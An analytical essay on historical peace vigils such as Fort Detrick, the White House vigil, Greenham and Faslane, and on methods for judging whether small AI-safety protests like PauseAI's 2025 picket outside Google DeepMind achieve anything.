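One objection to witness is that it can excuse almost any waste of effort. If no result counts against a vigil, the people in it never have to ask whether they could do more good elsewhere. Young's probation officer suggested that he write articles and give lectures instead, which would not make people angry. Young answered that pacifists had been doing that for 25 years and the officer hadn't even noticed. His answer was a good reason to doubt articles and lectures, but it didn't show that vigils worked any better.

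Young cared about results. He wrote that he would gladly stop if someone showed him that such protests did more harm than good, though he thought nobody could know their total effect. He didn't offer to stop if they were merely useless. But he criticised protests that put people off and wanted future ones to have clearer targets, so a person can believe in witness and still consider evidence.

People can also have a duty to object whether or not they succeed. An engineer who refuses to sign a false safety report has acted well even if the company finds someone else to sign it. The same reasoning can justify a protester spending an afternoon at a vigil. It doesn't justify an organiser who recruits volunteers by promising them influence and then, when they have none, says that influence was never the point.

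### Fort Detrick, 1959 to 1961

Young later joined a vigil outside Fort Detrick in Frederick, Maryland, where the US Army was developing biological weapons. According to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Appeal and Vigil at Fort Detrick Collected Records*, a regional branch of the pacifist Fellowship of Reconciliation began the vigil on 1 July 1959 and planned to stay five days. It lasted until 30 March 1961. By Young's count, more than 1,500 people took part. They wanted the army to give up biological weapons and the government to turn the fort into a world health centre.

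They eventually got something close to this. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and in 1971 he announced that the weapons research centre would become a cancer research centre. The army kept its research on defences against biological weapons.

By 1969 the vigil had been over for more than eight years, so it could have influenced Nixon only indirectly. Scientific critics of biological warfare had a more direct part. In a history dissertation on Fort Detrick, Vogel describes how these critics, who were outside the army's system of secrecy, contributed to the end of the research. Nixon's decision also followed a long government review that included proposals from his science advisers and the defence and state departments.

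The vigil's clearest legacy is its members' later activism. Its director, Lawrence Scott, moved to Washington with some of the others and founded the Peace Action Center, which held a vigil outside the White House on most days until it closed in 1963. The Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Lawrence Scott Papers* also trace his later work with A Quaker Action Group, which he helped found in 1966. The group organised a march from Washington to Fort Detrick against chemical and biological weapons.

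This looks like the benefit that PauseAI UK hopes for, an experienced group that is still there when politics changes. But Scott had organised protests against nuclear tests before he came to Fort Detrick, and he would probably have carried on without the vigil. It may have mattered more to people who had never protested before. Young wrote that it was a deep spiritual experience for many of them. He came to see the employees driving past as people much like him, and stopped thinking of himself as their judge.

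### The White House Peace Vigil

William Thomas began calling for nuclear disarmament outside the White House on 3 June 1981, with a sign that asked for "Wisdom and Honesty" (Deseret News, 2025). Others joined him, and volunteers kept the vigil going for 44 years. Ellen Thomas, whom he married, helped from 1984. *Evicted Peace Vigil Activists Stake Claim To Lost First Amendment Rights* (Zangas, 2026) reports that, after many arrests, a judge let them stay in Lafayette Park, across the street, on condition that somebody was always there.

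Keeping even one person there around the clock for that long takes about 388,000 hours. That would be enough for more than 4,000 three-hour pickets of 30 people each.

The vigil's main political achievement came from a petition. For three years the Thomases visited every congressional office annually to ask for a disarmament amendment to the Constitution. They told the Washington Post that some 1,500 visits had brought three replies, all saying that members needed to hear from their constituents first. Sanchez reported in *D.C. Ballot Becomes Ground Zero for Disarmament* (1993) that this gave them the idea of asking Washington's voters directly. City officials scoffed, but the couple and a small group of volunteers collected enough signatures to put the question, known as Initiative 37, on the ballot in September 1993.

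Washington, D.C., voters passed the anti-nuclear Initiative 37 by 41,008 votes to 31,904, according to Clardy (1993), in *Anti-nuke initiative OK'd by D.C. voters*. Eleanor Holmes Norton, the city's non-voting delegate in Congress, had said she would ignore the result. She thought disarmament policy didn't belong in the Constitution and worried that the initiative would hurt the city's hopes of statehood. After the vote she met the campaigners and agreed to introduce an ordinary bill instead, according to the Proposition One Committee's *Text of Initiative 37*, the campaign's own account.

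The official record supports the link. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Disarmament and Economic Conversion Act* (1994), which Norton introduced that January, names Initiative 37 in its opening line. When she introduced the latest version in March 2025, she again traced it to the city's peace activists and their 1993 initiative, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* (2025). Norton changed course and gave the activists' campaign as the reason, which few legislators have done in response to a small protest.

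Norton has introduced the bill 17 times, and it has never got out of committee, according to *Let's End the Whole Nuclear Era*, a web page of the Proposition One Campaign, which the Thomases helped to found. By the campaign's count, support peaked in 2021 at 14 co-sponsors out of 435 House members, and in three earlier sessions the bill had none. The 1994 version would have had little immediate effect even if it had passed, because it required the United States to disarm only after every other nuclear power had adopted comparable laws. Norton is due to retire in January 2027, so the campaigners will need a new sponsor.

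It is also unclear how much of this required the vigil. The Thomases met through protests in the park, and the vigil kept them working on disarmament for years. But they won the vote by collecting signatures at shopping centres, bus stops and churches, which two equally determined people could have done without a vigil.

The vigil also shows how little attention decades of persistence can attract. On 5 September 2025 a correspondent for a right-wing broadcaster complained about it to Donald Trump, who had by then been president for more than four and a half years. Trump said nobody had told him about it and ordered his staff to take it down. Officers removed the tent two days later as part of a clearance of homeless encampments, according to AP's *A decades-long peace vigil outside the White House is dismantled* (2025). The volunteers rebuilt it within hours, but Deseret News reported that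 officers completed the removal on 18 September.

Earlier presidents had been friendlier. Zangas, who is sympathetic to the vigil, writes that several had food sent out at Thanksgiving, though this was not a change in nuclear policy. Vigils in the park may become harder to hold. In July 2026 Treisman reported in *Trump wants to fence off the park closest to the White House* that the administration wanted permanent fencing around it.

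### Greenham Common

The best-known anti-nuclear vigil began as a march. In the summer of 1981 Ann Pettitt and three other women from west Wales organised a walk from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an air base in southern England where the British government had agreed to let the United States keep nuclear-armed cruise missiles. The marchers had meant to go home afterwards, but some stayed when the march attracted little attention. The camp they set up on 5 September lasted until 2000.

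Greenham soon grew from a small protest into a large one, and in December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around the base. Women also broke the law at times by cutting the fence and trying to stop missile convoys. Jean Hutchinson, who was there for almost the whole 19 years, went to prison more than 15 times.

The missiles arrived anyway in November 1983, a few months after the British government, which supported them, won re-election with a large majority. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles of this type, and the last missiles left Greenham in 1991.

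The missiles left, as the women had demanded, but a camp at one British base can't explain everything the treaty did. The treaty also removed missiles from bases in West Germany, Italy and Belgium, and far more from the Soviet side.

The timing also weakens the claim. President Ronald Reagan first offered to give up the planned missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own in November 1981, when the Greenham camp was about ten weeks old and little known. The hundreds of thousands of people who had marched in Bonn and London the month before are more likely to have influenced the offer.

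Historians disagree about how much even those crowds mattered. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives popular pressure much of the credit for arms control in the 1980s. Others think the Soviet Union agreed to the treaty because NATO had installed the missiles despite the protests, or because Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to end an arms race his country could not afford. These explanations are compatible. Protest may have pushed Western leaders into making an offer they didn't expect Moscow to accept, and Gorbachev then accepted it. The women of Greenham helped keep the missiles in the news during those years, but they were one part of a movement of millions.

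The women had a clearer success in court. The government had passed bylaws that made it an offence to enter the base. Hutchinson and another protester challenged them, and in 1990 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled the bylaws invalid because they interfered with local people's ancient rights to use the common. The ruling didn't remove any missiles, which were already being removed under the treaty, but the women could not have won it without being there.

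### Parliament Square and Faslane

Brian Haw's vigil affected the law in a way he didn't want. He set up camp opposite the British Parliament in June 2001 to protest against economic sanctions on Iraq, and stayed for almost ten years, through the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He stopped neither war, and the United Nations lifted most of the sanctions only after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Unlike Trump, British politicians knew who was camped outside. In 2005, partly to get rid of Haw, Parliament passed a law requiring police permission for any demonstration in an area around the building. The High Court ruled that the law didn't apply to him because his protest had started before it took effect. The government won on appeal, and in May 2006 police took away most of his placards during the night. The artist Mark Wallinger then made a replica of the whole display for the Tate Britain gallery,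 where more people may have looked at it closely than in the square.

The law also restricted other small protesters. At a nearby war memorial, Maya Evans read out the names of people killed in Iraq, and she was convicted under the law for it. Parliament repealed these rules in 2011, the year Haw died, but replaced them with a ban on tents and sleeping equipment in the square. A group can still hold an afternoon rally there, as PauseAI did in February 2025, but it can't easily camp there for years as Haw did.

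Haw therefore got a great deal of attention from legislators, but they focused on him instead of on Iraq. Officials facing a long vigil usually find it easier to deal with the people camped outside than with the issue they are protesting about.

Activists set up Faslane Peace Camp in June 1982 outside the naval base in western Scotland where Britain keeps its nuclear-armed submarines. The camp has avoided eviction and people still live in it, but it has not got the submarines removed. In the 1990s the government replaced their Polaris missiles with the more powerful Trident, and in July 2016 MPs voted by 472 to 117 to build a new generation of submarines.

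The camp at Faslane has political sympathy in Scotland. Nearly all of Scotland's MPs voted against the new submarines, and the Scottish National Party, which governs Scotland, wants nuclear weapons out of the country. But the party held that view before the camp existed. The people the activists live among largely agree with them, but they can't close the base because the government in London controls defence.

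### Why some vigils left more of a mark

A vigil's length is a poor guide to what it achieved. Faslane and the White House vigil both lasted more than four decades, and neither came near its main goal. The Fort Detrick vigil lasted 21 months. The events around a vigil seem to have mattered more than its length.

News coverage made a large difference, and staying in one place was a poor way to get it. Young writes that the opening meeting in Omaha attracted about thirty people, half of them from his own group, and that photographers took pictures of the empty chairs. Only two of the newspaper photographs he saw of the protest showed the signs clearly enough to read. The New York Times mentioned the protest only twice, once when a congressman's son went to prison and once because of "a tussle between two elderly men", Young and a man who fell over while trying to stamp on his toes.

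A group of about the same size did much better when it kept moving. Ten people left San Francisco in December 1960 to walk to Moscow for disarmament, and an average of about 35 people walked each day in the United States. After a couple of thousand miles they were getting good coverage in most towns and medium-sized cities, though not in the largest cities. More than 2,000 people asked to join the organisers' mailing list. The walkers were new to each town, whereas a reporter in Washington could pass the same tent for years and have nothing new to write.

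Protesters also benefited from having a legal route to their goals, but they had to leave the vigil to use it. The Thomases had an unusual route because Washington lets residents put a proposal on the ballot by petition. The women at Greenham found another route in the law on common land. The activists at Faslane have had nothing comparable, since no local vote or court has made Britain give up its submarines.

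A small protest can achieve more by starting or joining a larger one. In 1961 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told President John F. Kennedy that resuming nuclear tests would lead to more demonstrations against the American submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland. Kennedy described the conversation to members of Congress, and Young quotes a report of what he said. Young adds that the Scottish demonstrators got their methods from a small group in New London, Connecticut, who held vigils and tried to board submarines from boats.

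If Young is right, a handful of people in Connecticut gave a British prime minister cause to worry, through much larger crowds in Scotland. The United States still resumed nuclear tests within months, after the Soviet Union had done so, and in 1962 Britain let the Americans hold some of them at Christmas Island, then a British territory in the Pacific.

### The vigils nobody remembers

These five vigils are not a fair sample. People remember them because they lasted a long time, became enormous or ended in a confrontation, and most vigils did none of these. Young's examples of successful protest have the same weakness. He cites the women who picketed the White House for the vote, Gandhi's march against the salt tax and the early Quakers, all from movements that eventually won.

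Suppose activists hold 200 vigils, and the authorities later meet the demands made at ten of them. Historians write about those ten and ten of the other 190. Someone relying on these histories would conclude that half of all vigils succeed, when the true figure is at most 5 percent, since the authorities may have acted for other reasons.

Archives can partly correct for this, but they keep better records of organisations than of vigils, and a vigil that never led to an organisation may have left no papers. The Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Cheyenne Appeal Collected Records*, on an attempt in 1958 and 1959 to obstruct the building of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, take up one inch of shelf. So do the records of the Fort Detrick vigil, although it involved more than 1,500 people. The group that grew out of that vigil had an office and a staff, and the *Peace Action Center Records*,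 also at Swarthmore, fill twenty boxes.

A forgotten vigil didn't necessarily fail, either. Two decades before William Thomas arrived, the Peace Action Center held a vigil outside the White House for more than two years. In August 1963, shortly before the center closed, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. If the vigil were famous, people might credit it with the treaty based only on the dates.

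The longer a vigil lasts, the more likely it is that some of what the protesters want will happen for other reasons, and over decades it probably will. The American nuclear stockpile shrank by more than 80 percent during the 44 years of the White House vigil, mainly because the Cold War ended.

Studying only long vigils also creates a bias in the other direction, because it leaves out vigils that succeed quickly. Those that last for decades are mostly ones whose demands have not been met. Faslane and the White House vigil may therefore make persistence look less useful than it is, while Greenham makes it look more useful.

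## Judging a small protest when its effect cannot be isolated

A vigil that lasts decades is hard to judge because many other events in that time could explain any change. Fewer things happen in the week around a two-hour picket, but its effect is likely to be small and therefore hard to detect. It is also a single event, so researchers cannot average out chance as the rainfall studies did across thousands of counties. Most of what outsiders know about its results comes from the organisers, who need donors and volunteers to think it went well.

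Even within one week, many other causes are at work. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who thought public pushback was "emerging as a binding constraint" on AI, particularly on building data centres. A legislator who turned against AI that May had many reasons to do so besides a protest by thirty people.

### What a poll could detect

Suppose a picket raised support for a pause by 0.1 percentage points, from 50 to 50.1 percent. Across the United States, more than a quarter of a million adults would have changed their minds, an extraordinary result for one afternoon. To detect it, a pollster could question one random sample before the picket and another afterwards. The usual standards are a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real shift. Each sample would then need

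*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.001² ≈ 3.9 million people.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from those two standards, 0.5 × 0.5 measures how much answers vary when opinion is evenly split, and 0.001 is the shift.

Real polls are thousands of times smaller. YouGov's *Protests* (2026) had 1,140 respondents, and Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) had 1,741. Two polls the size of YouGov's would reliably detect only shifts of about 6 points or more, and two the size of Change Research's only shifts of about 5 points or more. Questioning the same people twice would reduce the number needed, because most people's answers don't change much. But even if the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.9, the pollster would need about 390,000 people.

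An ordinary poll would find no change whether a picket had a small effect or none, so that result isn't evidence that the picket failed or that it worked. A much larger poll might detect a shift, but it couldn't show whether the picket or that week's news had caused it.

### Evidence that would exist only if the protest mattered

Evaluators who can't measure an effect can look for traces of it. In process tracing, they work out what evidence each step from cause to result should have left, such as meeting minutes, an email or an official's statement, and then look for it. Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, give an example from the World Bank, which wanted to know whether its research had influenced reforms in a middle-income country. If it had, the reforms would have to overlap at least slightly with the bank's ideas, but some overlap would prove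 little because a think tank in the country had reached similar conclusions. Finding the bank's particular wording in the final reform document would be much stronger evidence, provided nobody else had proposed anything similar.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, calls the first kind of check a hoop test. An explanation that fails it is eliminated, but passing proves little. The check on wording is a smoking-gun test, which can confirm an explanation but only slightly weakens one that fails. Many clues are only "straws in the wind", which suggest an explanation without proving it. Collier's example is the guard dog in a Sherlock Holmes story that did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew the intruder but doesn't prove who he was. Ideally, a single piece of evidence would confirm one explanation and eliminate the rest, but such evidence is rarely available, according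 to BetterEvaluation, a website for evaluators.

To illustrate how a smoking gun works with invented numbers, suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a picket influenced a company's decision. If it did, there is a 30 percent chance that an internal email cites the picket as a reason. If it didn't, the chance of such an email is only 1 percent. Finding one would raise the investigator's estimate from 10 to 77 percent. Searching every email and finding nothing would lower it only to about 7 percent.

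A lack of evidence that a protest worked should slightly lower confidence that it did, but only if somebody has searched for that evidence. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket, where finding none is strong evidence that there isn't any. Nobody outside an AI company can search its email, so the lack of a public message about a picket is hardly evidence that the picket had no effect.

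### Looking for traces of the DeepMind protest

The protest outside Google DeepMind on 30 June 2025 suits this method because PauseAI published three specific demands beforehand. It asked for a definition of deployment, a timetable for safety reports, and the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests.

Dates rule out some possible successes. The timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* places both Google's first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the addition to it in April. A longer report appeared in late June, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. News of the coming protest could at most have hurried that report along, though the timing makes it look like a quick win for the protesters. In May, Google had already promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a technical report would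 follow once the 2.5 models were generally available, and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in June* confirms that the Pro model reached that stage in June.

The clearest change came in August, while TIME was preparing its story on the politicians' letter. Google, which had until then kept its outside testers anonymous, named three of them (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and acknowledged its delay in sharing the model with the UK's AI Security Institute. This partly met the third demand, but only for one model. The letter probably helped, since Google was answering questions for an article about it, although Google might by then have given any reporter the same answer.

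The disclosure is harder to connect with the protest. The letter repeated the protesters' three demands almost exactly, but PauseAI was behind both, so the match shows only that it kept asking for the same things. If the politicians had written the letter themselves, the matching wording would have been strong evidence that the protest influenced them. PauseAI's members had also emailed their MPs to ask them to sign, which explains the signatures at least as well as a protest most MPs never saw.

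Google's later disclosures were mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers only to "third party evaluator(s)" in its passages on outside testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In December Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three companies as testers of its models, including Gemini 3, when it announced a closer partnership with the institute. The protesters had wanted names and dates for every release, so this was at best a partial success.

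Google may also have had other reasons to give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Fortune (2025) had reported in April that critics thought Google had broken its commitments. Google may also have been keeping up with its competitor Anthropic, which gave the institute an early version of a model that September, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

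The table lists evidence that could strengthen or weaken the case for the protest.

| Evidence to look for | If it exists | If a proper search finds none | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Google email or minute giving the protest as a reason for a decision | Strong support | Slightly weaker case | None |
| A record that Google decided to share Gemini 3 Pro after 30 June, not before | Hardly any support, since many things happened after June | An earlier decision would rule the protest out as its cause | None |
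| A politician's statement that the protest led them to sign the letter | Strong support for that link only | Moderately weaker case | None |
| PauseAI's definition of deployment in a Google policy | Strong support for the campaign, though not for the protest alone | Slightly weaker case | Two later versions of Google's safety framework to check |

Google DeepMind dates those versions to 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. Anyone could compare them with the demand, so this is the easiest check in the table.

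### Testing the chain link by link

Contribution analysis starts from the organisers' own account of how their work was supposed to succeed and checks each link. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution Analysis*, recommends it where an experiment isn't practical. Evaluators can reasonably conclude that a programme contributed to a result if four things hold:

- there were plausible reasons to expect it to work;
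- the planned activities took place;
- the expected chain of results followed;
- the evaluators have looked at other influences and either found them unimportant or given them their share of the credit.

Mayne also asks at the outset whether a programme could plausibly make an important contribution, given its size and the size of the problem. If not, further analysis may be wasted effort. By this standard, it is worth investigating whether a picket led to a newspaper article or a politician's signature, but not whether it brought about a worldwide pause.

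The DeepMind protest may have made volunteers keener to email their MPs, and those emails may have led in turn to signatures, the TIME story and Google's disclosure. There is good evidence for the later steps, but nobody has shown that the protest made volunteers more likely to write to their MPs. PauseAI could check this fairly easily by asking everyone who wrote whether they had been at the protest and whether they had been writing to politicians before it. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide to evaluating advocacy, recommends challenging the first draft of any success story in this way.

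A comparison with other companies might also help. TIME noted that xAI had not released a safety report for its Grok 4 model, and Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said the group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby. If Google then improved faster than companies without a picket, that would be slightly stronger evidence that the protest worked than if PauseAI had picked a company that looked ready to give in and might have improved anyway. The evidence would still be weak, because Google differs from xAI in many other ways.

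Contribution analysis is weak because "contribution" can mean anything from deciding the outcome to having been present. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges that evaluators have become unsure which claims the method supports. Organisers who use it should say what they think would have happened without the protest.

### Writing down the forecast first

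After a protest, it is easy to find something that went well. Suppose organisers watch for 20 possible successes, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of happening anyway. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, even if the protest achieves nothing.

Researchers in several fields faced a similar problem when they couldn't reproduce many prominent results. As Bennett explains in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, one response was to register studies in advance. Protesters could do the same by publishing, before each picket, how many people and articles they expect, and what they want the target to do and by when. They would also have to report the pickets that failed.

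PauseAI in effect set some measures of success before the DeepMind protest. It predicted more than 100 attendees, but Shu counted about 60. Its three demands are also a fair measure, because it couldn't change them afterwards. Early access to Gemini 3 Pro was not among them, so anyone who now calls that the protest's main achievement has chosen the measure after seeing the result.

Unexpected results can still be real, but TASO advises that the more evaluators change their explanation to fit the facts, the more important it is to test the new version on fresh evidence. If PauseAI now thinks pressure on Google works mainly through access for the institute, it could test this by predicting what Google will do with its next major model.

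### What an afternoon's picket costs

A group can judge a picket without knowing its full effect by comparing its cost with results it can count. The San Francisco protest of October 2023 drew 30 to 40 people. The organiser put the cash cost at around $2,000, excluding their own salary, and called the event cheap. One participant objected online that many of those present had time worth over $100 an hour, so the real cost was above $10,000. If 35 people each gave three hours at $100 an hour, their time was worth $10,500, and the total cost was $12,500 with the cash.

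Other readers doubted that attendees would otherwise have spent their Saturday earning $100 an hour. Most salaried people don't earn more by working an extra weekend hour. The participant replied that the protest had been more tiring than ordinary work, and that each hour there had probably displaced more than an hour of work. Another attendee suggested valuing weekend work at about half the normal rate, and would have paid "quite a bit of money" to go, so for someone like that the afternoon was partly a benefit.

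Using the highest cost figure, the protest cost about $5 for each of the roughly 2,500 people who may have noticed it. That is a lot for a brief look at a placard, so the protest is justified only if it had a more lasting effect.

Suppose a small protest produced two news articles, one meeting with a legislator's aide and three recruits who would not have joined otherwise. Dividing the whole cost by each kind of result would count the same cost three times. It is better to value the smaller results first and subtract that value from the total cost. If the articles and the meeting are worth $500 each, the cost of the three recruits is the total minus $1,500.

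| Value of attenders' time | Total cost | What each recruit must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 | $167 |
| $50 an hour | $7,250 | $1,917 |
| $100 an hour | $12,500 | $3,667 |

The value of a recruit varies widely. Someone who comes to one more picket and drops out is worth very little, but a volunteer at PauseAI's London training conference in June 2025 went on to initiate and fund the next one, in Brussels. Suppose an ordinary recruit is worth $200 and one who becomes a major organiser is worth $100,000. If one recruit in 200 becomes a major organiser, the average value is about $700, and the protest is worthwhile only if attendees' time is counted as free. If one in 50 does, the average is about $2,200, and the protest is worthwhile even with their time valued at $50 an hour. At one in ten, the average far exceeds what is needed at any of these hourly rates.

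Organisers would struggle to tell which of these is right. Twenty protests with three recruits each would bring in 60 people, and even if one in 50 recruits becomes a major organiser, there is a 30 percent chance that none of the 60 would. Critics and supporters can therefore reasonably disagree for years over the same records. It is also hard to credit a picket alone. The Brussels funder, for example, had come for a conference that included a protest. If conferences recruit such people more cheaply, a picket could pass this test and still be a poor use of the money.

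### Social Change Lab and its critics

Social Change Lab, a research group with links to effective altruism, spent six months evaluating protest by reviewing studies, polling the British public, interviewing academics and policymakers, and estimating cost-effectiveness. It concluded that most protest movements have little success, but that a few achieve enough to justify funding a range of movements.

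The group estimated that Extinction Rebellion may have prevented between 0.1 and 71 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions for each pound spent, with a middle estimate of 8, and called this its most uncertain finding. The top of the range is about 700 times the bottom. An estimate this uncertain can't show whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, but it can show which assumptions matter most.

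One critic thought Social Change Lab's conclusions were overconfident because the group had rated the strength of evidence by counting the studies that supported each claim. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would find an effect by chance, and counting only those 50 would make the evidence look strong. Social Change Lab answered that it had also looked for contrary studies, and that all five good studies of protest and voting had found a positive effect in at least some cases. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, and the group accepted that there was probably some of this bias.

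The critic and Social Change Lab also disagreed about the group's polls, which compared support for climate policy before and after disruptive climate protests and found no loss. The critic suspected that the protests made people feel they ought to express concern about the climate, which could hide a backlash. Social Change Lab thought this unlikely because only 18 percent of respondents supported the protests. But, as the critic replied, people can dislike protesters and still want to sound concerned. Social Change Lab itself gave the polls little weight.

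The critic later accepted that some of the objections rested on unclear wording, and trusted the work somewhat more. Its main limitation for judging small AI protests is that Social Change Lab mostly studied movements with at least 1,000 active participants and chose unusually influential ones. Social Change Lab acknowledged that almost no studies had looked at small protests, although most protests are small.

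### Studies that could settle more

Organisers could randomly choose where to protest. Suppose British campaigners plan to ask MPs for a meeting about AI, and first hold a small picket outside the local offices of a randomly chosen half of them. If 30 percent of MPs normally agree and a picket raises this to 50 percent, the campaigners would need about 90 MPs in each half to detect the difference reliably. With 20 in each half, they would probably miss it. No AI group is likely to manage 90 local pickets in a month, but several groups could use the same method and combine their results over a few years.

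Organisers picketing a single office could choose the dates at random. They would list pairs of suitable days, toss a coin to decide which day in each pair gets a picket, and compare local news stories and sign-ups on days with and without one. Pairing the days would let them keep some control over timing, which matters for press coverage. The days in a pair would have to be far enough apart for the effect of a picket on the first to fade before the second.

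Surveys of company staff and legislators' aides could show whether they noticed a protest. Independent researchers would need to question them anonymously before and after a picket, along with similar people at an office without one. They could also ask about an invented protest. If 10 percent of staff say they remember the real picket and 8 percent say they remember the invented one, hardly anybody noticed the real one. A company may well refuse to take part, and people who answer picketers' questions on the pavement are a poor substitute for a proper sample.

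Recruits are easier to track. A group could print a different sign-up code on the flyers for each picket, then check after six months and a year who was still active and what they had done. It could do the same for people who joined through a talk or a conference, and compare the cost per active member. It could also vary the message. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*, Social Change Lab found that AI-enabled warfare worries people more than other AI risks and is the most likely to prompt protest. If so, a picket about autonomous weapons should bring in more recruits than one about extinction, though those recruits may not want a pause.

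For the DeepMind protest, somebody could start with a freedom of information request asking the AI Security Institute when Google first offered it early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Officials might refuse on commercial grounds, but a date before 30 June 2025 would show that the protest had not prompted the offer.
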